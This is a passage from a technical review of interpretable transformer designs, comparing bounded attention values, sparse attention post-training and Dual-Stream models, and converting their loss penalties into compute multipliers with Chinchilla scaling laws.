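The frozen token stream, which all four models share, may explain why they survived, but the test included no single-stream transformer for comparison. Ordinary transformers have survived similar treatment elsewhere, however. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Hard Retrieval Decoder Attention for Transformers*, took a finished English–German translation model and made every attention head in its decoder, which writes the translation, attend to just one token. The model's score on BLEU, which measures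 overlap with human translations, fell by only 1.21 points from about 27.5. When they trained a model with this restriction from the start, the loss disappeared. Extending the restriction to the encoder, which reads the source text, lowered the score to 26.60. So some ordinary attention layers seem to need blending much less than others.

A model can also keep working when its attention is altered because it doesn't depend much on the details of that attention. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced all the attention matrices in BERT and similar models with constant ones, the same for every input. Performance fell by 8% on average and by no more than 20%. A constant matrix cannot select the relevant token in a particular sentence, so most of these models' performance evidently didn't depend on precise selection. It is hard to say whether a 16% increase in a Dual-Stream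 model's loss is small without knowing how much the loss would rise with constant or random attention.

The test might also be harder with longer texts. The Dual-Stream models read at most 512 tokens. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, studied much larger models that had to find an answer in up to 128,000 tokens. Passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer received attention scores close to those of the passage that did. When scores are this close, a slight error could cause sharpening to put nearly all the attention on the wrong passage.

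### Conflicting figures and untested scale

Several of the paper's figures conflict. Kerce and Fox report the same four losses, from 2.42 to 2.62, both for models whose token stream changes and for models whose token stream is frozen. A Kronecker model with six heads has a loss of 2.48 in the mixing comparison and 2.84 in the study of head counts, although both experiments used a vocabulary of about 4,000 and three passes over the data. A frozen Kronecker model with the larger vocabulary has a loss of 2.66 in the comparison of streams and 1.84 before sharpening. The 1.84 loss is close to those of the models trained on TinyStories, so the sharpening test may have used different text.

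The paper also describes its models inconsistently. The main text gives about 23 million parameters, a width of 516 and six heads, while the appendix gives about 29 million parameters, a width of 512, eight heads and a vocabulary of 32,000. Comparisons within one table may still be sound, but comparisons between tables are risky, which is another reason not to treat the combined penalty of 6% as precise.

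Kerce and Fox removed each stream in turn from a trained model to check that the two carry different information. The loss rose from 2.85 to 3.12 without the context stream and to 3.89, or by 36%, without the token stream. Replacing the token stream with embeddings of random words raised the loss to 3.65, or by 28%. They write that random words did more harm than removing the token stream, but their table shows that removal did more harm.

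The comparison is also hard to interpret, because words enter the model only through the token stream. If the stream had been missing from the first layer, the model would have had no information about the text, and a loss of 3.89 seems too low for that. The researchers probably removed it only near the end, after the feed-forward layers had used it. If so, the test shows that both streams help with the final prediction, but not that they have separate functions in the earlier layers.

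Kerce and Fox acknowledge that school materials probably make readable structure easier to learn than text from the web would, and that the drop in performance could be greater in larger models if varied language depends more on computation spread across many heads. Apart from the tests of individual heads, they measured only loss and did not use benchmarks or human ratings of the generated text. This matters especially for the frozen setting, because in the models He and colleagues tested, a small rise in loss came with a much larger drop in question-answering performance.

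## Attention values bounded between 0 and 1, which act as readable detectors

The Dual-Stream Transformer limits how heads exchange content, but a reader still cannot tell what that content is. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) tries to solve this by changing only the values, not the attention map, so that each number a head moves can measure whether a particular feature, such as being a place name, holds at a token.

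### A sigmoid on every value

In an ordinary head, the entries of a value vector can be any size. Here each one passes through the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

V = σ(XW_V)

head output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V W_O

X stacks the residual streams of all positions, W_V is the value matrix, and W_O is the output projection. The sigmoid adds no parameters. Each entry of V is called a channel, and a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,216 of them, 64 per head. If a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two positions whose values on its "place name" channel are 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum on that channel is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

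A Boolean variant splits the value matrix into two halves, which produce two sets of detectors, A and B. The value then consists of the products AB ("A and B") and A(1 − B) ("A and not B"). If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the products are 0.18 and 0.72.

The bound also reduces the problem of value vectors having different lengths, since no channel can exceed 1. But the output projection is unrestricted, so it can still give one channel far more influence than another.

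An earlier version restricted the output instead. It tied what each head wrote to the vocabulary, so that one could read the result as scores for words, but the heads collapsed into constants that did not depend on the text. This happened because some words are much more common than others. In a toy language with two words, one of which makes up 90% of the text, predicting 50% for each gives a loss of 0.69 nats, while always predicting 90% and 10% gives 0.33. A constant output is enough for that improvement, and heads tied to the vocabulary could produce it directly, so they learned to do that without learning to detect anything. Oskin therefore restricts what a channel detects and lets training determine what the head writes.

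### Training channels to fire rarely and decisively

A number between 0 and 1 need not mean anything to a reader. A channel that hovers around 0.5 on every word is bounded and useless. Two penalties, added to the ordinary training loss, are meant to prevent this:

sparsity: 0.001 × Σ v

crispness: 0.003 × Σ v(1 − v)

The first penalty pushes every value *v* towards 0, so that a channel fires only where it helps prediction. The second penalty is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each value towards the nearer end. The sparsity penalty would achieve little without the sigmoid, because training could make all the values ten times smaller and the output projection ten times larger, reducing the penalty without changing the model's behaviour.

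Single detectors were most selective with both the crispness and sparsity penalties, but Boolean ones did better with crispness alone because a conjunction is already rare. If A and B each fire on 10% of tokens and are independent, both fire on only 1%. Adding the sparsity penalty left fewer than 1% of the A and B values above 0.9.

Crispness can also kill detectors by itself. Oskin shows why with an identity, in which μ is a channel's average value:

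average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

A channel that is 1 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest has μ = 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A channel stuck at 0 also has a penalty of zero, and training reaches that state more easily. To counter this, a third penalty applies to any channel whose variance falls below 0.003. In a model with readable attention and feed-forward layers, this third penalty raised the share of selective attention channels from 20% to 45%. Part of this rise comes from training directly on the measure, because 0.003 is also the threshold that defines a selective channel.

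### How selectivity was measured

The first tests covered five versions of the design, each with 125 million parameters and ordinary feed-forward layers. Two versions had single detectors in 6 or all 12 heads per layer, and three had Boolean detectors in 6, 9 or 12 heads. A channel counted as selective if, over about 25,000 tokens of held-out text, its variance was at least 0.003 and more than half of its values lay within 0.1 of either 0 or 1. With the sparsity penalty alone, 44% to 62% of channels were selective. The share rose with depth and reached 70% to 95% in the last five layers.

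These criteria are looser than they sound. If A and B are both an indecisive 0.3, their product is 0.09, which counts as decisively off. In the Boolean versions with the highest figures, only about a third of the A and B values were within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

When all heads had detectors and both penalties applied, 59% of channels were selective, but only 0.1% of all values exceeded 0.9. The selective channels must therefore have exceeded 0.9 on fewer than 0.2% of tokens on average, too rarely to produce the required variance. Most of their variation must come from intermediate values, so these individual detectors switch off clearly but seldom switch fully on.

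The count is also unstable. Oskin found that in later models, typical channels had variances only a few times the threshold, and the selective share could change by tens of percentage points between checkpoints. Ordinary values have no upper or lower limit to be near, so the measure cannot show how much more readable these heads are than ordinary ones.

### Scores against an ordinary model

The table gives the results with the penalties that suited each design. ARC-Easy consists of multiple-choice science questions from schools.

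| Heads with bounded values | Selective channels | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | BLiMP | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | | 25.4% | 109.4 | 80.7% | 41.2% |
| 6 of 12, single | 57% | 25.7% | 112.5 | 80.7% | 38.8% |
| 12 of 12, single | 59% | 23.1% | 146.2 | 80.3% | 37.9% |
| 6 of 12, Boolean | 44% | 25.4% | 116.2 | 79.7% | 40.6% |
| 9 of 12, Boolean | 48% | 23.7% | 131.1 | 80.2% | 40.7% |
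| 12 of 12, Boolean | 56% | 23.7% | 144.4 | 80.4% | 38.5% |

The clearest harm from bounding every head is higher LAMBADA perplexity. With single detectors and the sparsity penalty alone, perplexity was even higher, at 189.6, and accuracy fell to 21.4%. The increase from 109.4 to 189.6 adds 0.55 nats of loss on the target word.

Nearly all the designs' LAMBADA accuracies lie between 22% and 27%, which is the argument for calling them level with the baseline. Each result comes from one training run at one size, so some scatter is inevitable. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight ordinary models of this size that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Five trained properly and scored between 24.8% and 27.4%, while the other three ended up clearly worse. Two equally good designs could therefore differ by 2.6 points by chance, and a real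 difference of that size could go unnoticed.

But the band of 22% to 27% is about twice as wide as that. Across all combinations of penalties, all six models with every head bounded scored below the worst of the five successful ordinary models. On average they were about three points behind. If the evaluations are comparable, fully bounding attention probably lowers scores, though six of the nine partly bounded models fell within the ordinary range.

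The ARC-Easy results suggest the same conclusion, but less clearly. All 15 of these models scored below the ordinary model, by up to 4.1 points. They may be slightly worse, or the ordinary model, which is the baseline for every comparison, may have scored high by chance.

### Why some mixtures of heads fail to train

A sixth version, with nine single-detector heads and three ordinary ones per layer, failed at both depths tested, 4 and 12 layers. The failure is odd because models with six or twelve bounded heads trained without trouble. In the 12-layer run, perplexity fell normally for about 16,000 steps and then climbed until an automatic check stopped training at step 30,250.

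At that point, between 68% and 99% of the bounded channels in three early layers were stuck near 0 or 1, where the sigmoid has almost no gradient. In two of those layers, each ordinary head was adding a vector more than 100 times as large as a bounded head's. This is probably because ordinary heads have to represent whatever bounded heads cannot, and three were too few. As their output grew, it pushed more sigmoids to their limits, which left the ordinary heads with even more to represent. If so, six ordinary heads are enough to avoid this feedback loop, and it cannot occur in a model with none.

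The measurements come from about 14,000 steps into the failure, so they don't show what started it. The Boolean version with the same nine-to-three split trained normally. Three of the eight ordinary models in Oskin's later study also failed, though less dramatically, so two failed runs are not conclusive evidence against the mixture.

### Joining the heads to a readable feed-forward layer

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) applies the same idea to the transformer's feed-forward layers. Some units compute AB or A(1 − B) from bounded detectors, and others, called quantifiers, track whether a feature has occurred recently in the text. The rest are ordinary units, kept for stability. Models with up to half of the layer Boolean finished training, but every model with 75% or more diverged.

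Combining this layer with fully Boolean attention gives a 125M-parameter model that is partly readable from end to end. All twelve variants, which had a quarter or half of the feed-forward layer made readable, trained successfully. They scored 24.5% to 26.6% on LAMBADA and 79.8% to 81.6% on BLiMP, close to the ordinary model on both. On ARC-Easy, all of them again scored lower than the ordinary model, at 37.4% to 39.9%.

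The two readable models that continued training for a second pass over the data fell further behind the ordinary model. Its LAMBADA perplexity dropped to 78.1, while theirs reached only 98.2 and 94.6. On BLiMP, they trailed by 1.4 and 3.0 points, compared with less than a point after the first pass.

The readable design may also make ordinary prediction slightly worse. Oskin reports a perplexity of 20.1 on held-out text for the later readable model with the variance penalty. The ordinary models that trained properly in Oskin's eight-run comparison ranged from 19.0 to 19.65. If the test text was the same, the readable model was about 0.06 nats worse than the best of these models and slightly worse than the worst.

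Attention became less readable in the combined model. Only 30% to 35% of its channels were selective, compared with 54% to 60% for Boolean attention with an ordinary feed-forward layer. Nearly all the rest were constant, mostly in the shallow layers. The readable feed-forward layer may take over the simple local work that shallow attention would otherwise do. The crispness penalty probably caused some of the constant channels, since the variance penalty revived many of them. But even in Oskin's most readable model, the selective share was 18% in the first six layers and 78% in the last six.

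The combined model can explain some predictions as a sum of named parts. For "It was the best of times, it was the", it gave "worst" a probability of 83%. The largest contributors included a feed-forward unit that promotes superlatives and another that promotes negations. No attention head added more than 0.77 to the score, compared with 2.14 for the strongest feed-forward unit, so the readable attention values explain little of this example. The superlative unit computes "one kind of determiner and not another" (determiners are words such as "the"). This operation is explicit, but it is not obvious why it should promote superlatives.

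### Names without interventions

Attention channels are named according to the words that activate them most. One channel in the middle of the network responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", which suggests that it detects abstract concepts, and another responded to "everyone", "users" and "politicians". About half of the channels examined had a clear theme. In the later model, half of all attention channels were selective, but Oskin could cleanly interpret only 18 of the 72 heads in the deeper layers.

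Nobody has reported switching a named attention channel off or on to see whether predictions change as its name implies. The available interventions are on feed-forward units. When Oskin disabled a unit that seemed to separate function words from content words, the loss changed by less than 0.001 nats. Removing that distinction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. The model therefore used the distinction, but many other units carried the same information. If attention channels are equally redundant, a correct name would not show that a particular head mattered.

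### What the attention map still leaves out

Bounded values make it easier to name what a head moves. But they are computed from the mixed residual stream, so unlike the frozen values in Late Fusion, they are not tied to the word at their position. A "place name" channel might fire at "city" because an earlier head copied information there from "Paris".

The sigmoid even makes it harder to divide a value among the words that produced it, because it is non-linear, like the feed-forward layers. Suppose that "city" and "Paris" each contribute 2 to the input of a sigmoid. The channel's value is then σ(4) = 0.98. Removing either contribution lowers it by 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.48, so neither word has a fixed share.

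In the combined model, the quantifiers carry features forward inside the feed-forward layer, so attention is no longer the only route between positions. Oskin found that the quantifiers typically lose half their strength in about 1.5 tokens. In "more interesting than", a quantifier that fires on "more" could still be at 63% of its strength on "interesting" and raise the score of "than", even if no attention head gave "more" any weight.

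## Sparse post-training, which removes attention links from an existing model

Most of the designs described so far require training a new model from scratch. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary trained model and fine-tunes it to use as few attention links as possible. A link is a non-zero attention weight from one position to another in one head. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every ordinary head links each position to all the earlier ones. After fine-tuning, fewer than one in 200 links remain, and the model predicts text almost as well as before.

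Draye and colleagues illustrate the aim with two toy models that add two-digit numbers. The ordinary model spreads its attention over all the positions. In the sparse one, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits it depends on, and a second layer attends to the carried digit only when there is one.

### An on-off gate for every pair of positions

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, developed the method for a model that predicts how objects in a scene will move. For each pair of positions *i* and *j*, a head draws a gate that is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). The query and key determine the probability that it is open:

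P(Aᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function. The gates then multiply the ordinary attention weights, entry by entry:

SparseAttn(Q, K, V) = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ / √d)] V

Suppose that keys have 64 numbers, so that √d is 8, and that a position can attend to three others:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query · key | 8 | −8 | −16 |
| Softmax weight | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
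| Chance that the gate is open | 99.97% | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| Likely weight after gating | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, while the gates depend on the scores' absolute level. Fine-tuning can therefore close gates by lowering all the scores together, without changing the softmax weights the model has already learned.

Training uses Gumbel-Softmax, as with Transformer Programs. But here the gates are exactly 0 or 1 for every prediction during training, so the model never learns to depend on the kind of blends that made Transformer Programs lose accuracy at extraction.

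The gated weights need not add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to fetch can close all its gates. An ordinary head's weights must add up to 1, and GPT-2's heads put the spare weight on the start of the text, much as BERT's put it on separators. Draye and colleagues found that attention to the start marker stayed high through the later layers of the ordinary GPT-2 but was close to zero from the sixth of the 12 layers onward in the sparse version.

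### A penalty that adjusts its own strength

Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of open gates in a layer:

E|A| = Σᵢⱼ σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

The simplest approach would be to add this number to the training loss with a fixed weight. Lei and colleagues found that the result was sensitive to the weight, and that too strong a penalty left the model with no connections at all. The method therefore sets a limit on the loss and removes as many links as it can within that limit:

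minimise Σₗ E|Aₗ| subject to CE ≤ τ

CE, the cross-entropy, is the usual loss in nats, and τ is the target. Training combines the two parts with a multiplier, λ:

max over λ > 0, min over θ: Σₗ E|Aₗ| + λ(CE − τ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The multiplier sets how much prediction counts relative to removing links. Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, introduced a rule of this form for adjusting it:

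λ ← λ · exp(η(CE − τ))

The step size η controls how quickly λ changes, and a moving average smooths the difference between the loss and the target. λ grows when the loss is above the target, which makes training focus on prediction, and shrinks when the loss is below it, which lets training remove more links. The exponential keeps λ positive. With a step size of 0.01, a loss that stayed 0.05 nats above the target would raise λ by about 65% over 1,000 steps.

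When the larger model's loss spiked about 100,000 steps into fine-tuning, the penalty on links weakened automatically, as intended, until the model recovered. Draye and colleagues also added a term that rewards the sparse model for matching the original's predictions, which made training more stable.

### How much performance the method gives up

Draye and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each run used a single Nvidia H100 processor.

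| Model | Original loss | Target | Final loss | Links kept | Passage length | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% | 64 tokens | 7 days |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% | 512 tokens | 14 days |

The paper describes its method as making attention sparse "without sacrificing performance", but the target losses for GPT-2 and OLMo are both above the original loss. Perplexity rises by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. The targets allow this increase because tighter ones make training slower.

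The true loss in performance may be somewhat larger. The sparse GPT-2 received 1.2 million extra training steps on 64-token passages, and an ordinary GPT-2 would probably also have improved from the same training. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same extra training.

In a smaller experiment, Draye and colleagues removed attention links from Meta's LLaMA 3.2 1B, using passages of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its links and found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary version. On a similar test with a hidden passkey, the sparse version scored 92.2% and the ordinary version 92.5%. They present the sparse OLMo's benchmark scores in a chart and describe them as close to the original's.

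These retrieval results are reassuring because He and colleagues found that a small increase in loss can hide a large drop in question answering. But looking up one fact needs few attention links, and Draye and colleagues acknowledge that they have not properly explored tasks that require dense attention, such as combining information from many positions.

The percentages also understate the complexity of the maps. If they refer to pairs in which a position attends to itself or an earlier one, a head in the sparse GPT-2 keeps about five links in a 64-token passage, and a head in the sparse OLMo keeps about 580 in a 512-token passage. OLMo has 1,024 heads, so it keeps nearly 600,000 links in total. In the LLaMA experiment, 0.4% of a full-length passage is about 16 links per position in every head. A fixed percentage allows more links per token as the text gets longer.

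Sparsity also doesn't make the model faster, at least in the current implementation. The model still computes a score for every pair of tokens to determine which gates to open, and it runs slightly slower than with standard fast attention.

### Fewer heads and links per task

The main evidence that sparsity helps interpretability comes from circuits, which are the parts of a model that together produce a particular behaviour. In one task, the prompt is "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" and the model should continue with a number above 63. In another, the prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" and the model should continue with "John".

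To find a circuit, Draye and colleagues ran the model on both the original prompt and an altered one, for example with 1301 as the first year. They replaced each component's output on the original prompt in turn with its output on the altered one and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. They ranked the components by this drop, kept the top few, and set the rest to zero or to their average output. They then counted how many components they had to keep to preserve 90% of the preference.

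The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer links. Using one ranking for a whole task instead of a new one for each prompt gave similar results.

Circuits in the sparse models have fewer links partly because the models have 230 to 450 times fewer links overall. A circuit with 100 times fewer links is therefore a larger share of the links that remain, though it is still easier to read. The reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation has become more concentrated, because the penalty applies to links and not directly to heads.

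Testing one component at a time may also exaggerate the difference, because it may rank heads too low when they compensate for each other. If ordinary models have more of this redundancy, the method will overestimate the size of their circuits.

A bigger limitation is that the sparse model works differently from the original. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 and found that only 40% to 50% were the same. The strongest links in corresponding heads overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for heads matched at random. They regard this as expected, since they aim to reorganise the computation into a simpler form. But a circuit in the sparse model is therefore weak evidence about the original, so anyone who wants to rely on the explanation has to use the sparse model.

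### Following features through attention

Draye and colleagues also used a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates the output of the feed-forward layers as a sum of a few features, each of which can contribute to several later layers. Researchers use it to graph which features influence which others. In the sparse model, only a few heads carry a single influence between two positions, whereas dozens may do so in an ordinary model, making it hard to tell which heads mattered and why.

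Their example is the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which the sparse GPT-2 completes with "small". The simplified graph contains 82 features, most of which concern opposition, size, quoted text or the answer. A few heads connect "large" to the final position, and they attend almost exclusively to "large". The researchers then worked out which features had produced one head's queries and keys, which explained why it attended to "large". Backpacks and Late Fusion do not explain why a head attends where it does.

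The explanation is still approximate, because a transcoder doesn't reproduce the feed-forward layers exactly. The example also shows that the vector at one word still mixes in information from other words. Draye and colleagues found that the head attended to "large" because the vector there contained information about both size and opposition. The word "large" has nothing to do with opposition, so the information about opposition presumably came from "opposite". A reader who saw only the link would attribute the result to "large" alone.

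### Indirect routes between words

A sparse attention map has fewer links to follow, but each link can still carry information from several words. For example, if position 2 attends to position 1 in the first layer and position 3 attends to position 2 in the second, the first word can influence position 3 even though no head links position 3 to position 1.

Lei and colleagues dealt with this in SPARTAN by counting all the routes between positions across *L* layers:

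Ā = (Aᴸ + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

Aˡ lists the open gates in layer *l*, and the identity matrix I represents each position keeping its own content. In the example, the entry of Ā for positions 3 and 1 is 1, which records the indirect route. SPARTAN penalises the number of routes. The version for language models penalises only the links within each layer, so training does not directly discourage indirect routes.

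Even a very sparse model can have many such routes. By the estimate above, the sparse GPT-2 has slightly less than one link per position in each layer, counting all 12 heads. If those links were spread evenly, 12 layers would create about 1,700 routes into each position in a passage of only 64 tokens. Keeping only 0.22% of links therefore doesn't by itself prevent extensive mixing. Some words may still not reach every position, because real links are spread unevenly and many routes start at the same word.

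A closed gate doesn't completely block influence either, because the model applies the softmax before the gates. In the table of three positions, if a different word raised the score of position 2 from −8 to −4, its gate would still have a 98% chance of being closed, but the weight on position 1 would fall from 0.84 to 0.79.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, had already raised the problem of mixing. They trained small text classifiers with ordinary and sparse attention and measured how widely the influence on each hidden vector was spread across the input words. A score of 0 means one word has all the influence, and 1 means all words have equal influence. With sparse attention, the average score for transformers fell only from 0.76 to 0.72 on one set of film reviews, from 0.73 to 0.63 on another and from 0.48 to 0.46 on news topics. As attention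 became sparser, it also agreed less with other measures of a word's importance.

Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may even encourage mixing. Their own scores don't support this, because influence became slightly more concentrated in five of six comparisons. They also mention a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention helped explain predictions. They are still right that a model attending to only a few positions may be drawing on many words, because each position can hold information from several.

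Meister and colleagues' result may not carry over fully to sparse post-training. They studied attention over the output of an encoder, which had already mixed information from different words. Draye and colleagues remove links in every layer, which should reduce this mixing. Nobody appears to have measured the reduction, but one could do so by repeating Brunner and colleagues' test of how much each vector depends on its own token.

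### Fine-tuning compared with redesign

Sparse post-training works on existing models, adds no permanent parameters and lets researchers choose the acceptable loss in advance. Draye and colleagues have demonstrated it on a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas the Late Fusion and Dual-Stream models have fewer than 30 million. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) describes training a transformer from scratch with mostly zero weights. This simplifies more of the network but loses the advantage of starting from an existing model.

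No other group seems to have replicated the results or applied the method to a larger language model. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports the findings favourably, but Draye co-wrote it, so it isn't independent evidence. The survey lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation. That seems minor compared with the mixing of words, and fine-tuning an existing model also makes the method affordable.

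Fine-tuning provides no structural guarantee, unlike Late Fusion's frozen token stream. The model learns to use a small number of links on average, so unfamiliar text could open more gates, and the architecture doesn't limit what passes through them. The feed-forward layers remain as hard to read as before.

The two approaches restrict different things, so they could be combined. Adding gates to a model with a frozen token stream would limit both the number of links and the content each one carries. But the frozen stream would probably require training from scratch, or at least much more retraining than Draye and colleagues needed.

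## How the costs compare on one scale

Draye and colleagues decided in advance how much loss they would accept. Most of the other groups restricted the architecture first and then reported what it had cost, each with its own baseline and often its own unit. Surveys don't settle the matter either. Barez and colleagues put several interpretable-by-design methods in one table, but its columns cover only the approach, the gain in interpretability and the main limitation. The costs of the six main designs look like this:

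| Design | What it restricts | Model and training text | Baseline | Reported cost | Same parameters and compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | The vectors that make up a prediction | 170M parameters, 52 billion tokens of web text | Ordinary 124M transformer | None in perplexity | No: 37% more parameters, and each pass takes 1.4 times as long |
| Transformer Programs | Every variable and attention choice | Small models, mostly on inputs of up to 16 symbols | Ordinary transformers on the same tasks | From none to over 50 points of accuracy | No language-model loss to compare |
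| Late Fusion | The content that heads can fetch | 18.5M, children's stories | Ordinary 22.2M transformer | 5.2% higher loss | No: 17% fewer parameters, same data |
| Dual-Stream, Kronecker mixing | Exchange between heads | 23M or 29M, school materials | Dense model that already has two streams | 2.5% higher loss | No: fewer parameters, same data |
| Bounded values | The range of each value entry | 125M, one pass over web text | Ordinary 125M transformer | Parity on most tests, but higher LAMBADA perplexity | Yes |
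| Sparse post-training | The number of attention links | 7B, passages of 512 tokens | The same model before fine-tuning | 2.1% higher loss | Same parameters, but extra training |

Only the bounded-value comparison is properly matched. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) gave every model the same number of parameters, the same text and the same training schedule, but trained each model only once. Transformer Programs are excluded from what follows because accuracy at sorting symbols cannot be converted into loss on text.

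### Percentages, nats and perplexity

The 5.2% figure for Late Fusion and the 2.5% figure for the Dual-Stream Transformer are measured against different baselines, so they don't show that Late Fusion's interpretability tax is twice as large. Even with identical baselines, a percentage of loss would be a poor unit for the comparison.

What a percentage gap in loss means depends on how predictable the text is. Late Fusion's 5.2% is a gap of 0.095 nats, or 10% in perplexity (e^0.095 = 1.10). The ordinary GPT-2 in the sparse post-training study had a loss of 3.48 nats on its short passages, so a 5.2% increase there would be 0.18 nats and would raise perplexity by 20%.

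A percentage of loss also counts error that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. If this minimum were 1.5 nats for the children's stories, the ordinary transformer would have 0.31 nats of avoidable loss and Late Fusion would have 0.41. Late Fusion's avoidable loss would then be about 30% higher, although its total loss is only 5.2% higher.

Gaps in nats are easier to compare, because a given gap always raises perplexity by the same percentage:

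| Comparison | Gap in nats | Rise in loss | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack 170M against ordinary 124M | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Sparse GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 2% |
| Sparse OLMo-7B | 0.05 | 2.1% | 5% |
| Bounded values with a readable feed-forward layer | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.8% to 1.9% | 2% to 6% |
| Dual-Stream, against a dense two-stream model | 0.06 | 2.5% | 6% |
| Late Fusion | 0.095 | 5.2% | 10% |
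| Dual-Stream, estimated against an ordinary transformer | 0.14 | Just under 6% | 15% |

The bounded-value range comes from comparing one readable model with the worst and best of five ordinary ones, on the assumption that all six were tested on the same text. Differences in vocabulary affect comparisons in nats even when the text is the same.

### From a gap in loss to a multiple of compute

None of these gaps looks large. But loss falls slowly as training grows, so a small gap can be worth a lot of computation. The usual way to convert one into the other is a scaling law, a formula for how loss depends on the size of a model and the amount of training data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 ordinary transformers and fitted

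L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unavoidable loss. The other two terms together make up the reducible loss, R, which shrinks as models and datasets grow.

Training computation, C, is roughly proportional to N × D. For a given amount of it, the best balance between size and data is the one where

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

because anywhere else, moving some computation from one to the other would lower the loss. If developers keep to this balance as C grows, N rises in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)). Both terms then shrink at the same rate, and R falls in proportion to

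C^(−c), with c = ab/(a + b)

Now take an ordinary model with reducible loss R and a readable one that had the same computation but ended up *d* nats worse, at R + d. An ordinary model could have reached R + d with less. Solving for how much less gives the compute multiplier:

((R + d)/R)^(1/c)

This is how many times more computation the readable design needed to get to its loss than an ordinary transformer would have needed.

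The result depends heavily on the fitted constants, and the original ones were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 data points from a published chart by reading each point's position and colour, and repeated the fit without five outliers. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early, because the researchers had averaged the errors over data points instead of adding them up. Rounding in the published paper made the predictions worse still. A third fit, in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), used the same recovered data and came out almost identical to the second:

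| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 (unrounded) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.155 |
| Re-fit, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 | 0.178 |
| Re-fit, 2026 | 1.8172 | 477.8 | 0.3473 | 2,143.6 | 0.3672 | 0.178 |

With these exponents, a gap of 0.05 nats has the following cost. The model sizes are those at which the 2024 constants give each value of R:

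| Reducible loss | Ordinary model with that loss | Multiplier, c = 0.178 | Multiplier, c = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 400M parameters, 8 billion tokens | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.7B parameters, 54 billion tokens | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 35B parameters, 700 billion tokens | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The gap is the same in every row, but closing it takes a larger multiple of the original computation as models improve, because each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the last. If the gap instead shrank in proportion to R, the multiplier would stay constant. A design that was always 5% worse in reducible loss would need 1.3 times the computation at every size, and its gap would be only 0.01 nats in the last row. A single small experiment cannot distinguish these two cases, although they have very different implications for large models.

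A constant gap would also raise the readable design's minimum loss from E to E + d. To match the ordinary model's loss, the readable design would then need (R/(R − d))^(1/c) times as much computation. With a gap of 0.05 nats, it would need 5.0 times as much when R is 0.2, and once R falls to 0.05, no amount of computation would be enough.

### How far to trust the conversion

Even for ordinary models trained on web text, the multiplier is uncertain. Chinchilla, the 70B model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, has a reducible loss (R) of about 0.16 under the 2024 constants, so a gap of 0.05 nats corresponds to a multiplier of 4.7. Under the original constants, the same amount of computation gives R = 0.22 and a multiplier of 3.7. The original exponent is smaller, which raises the multiplier for a given gap, but the original fit also has a lower minimum loss.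 That leaves more reducible loss, which lowers the multiplier by more than the smaller exponent raises it.

Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for E. Moving E up or down by one standard error, with everything else fixed, changes Chinchilla's factor from 4.7 to either 3.8 or 6.4. Chinchilla is also larger than the models used in the fit, which had 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

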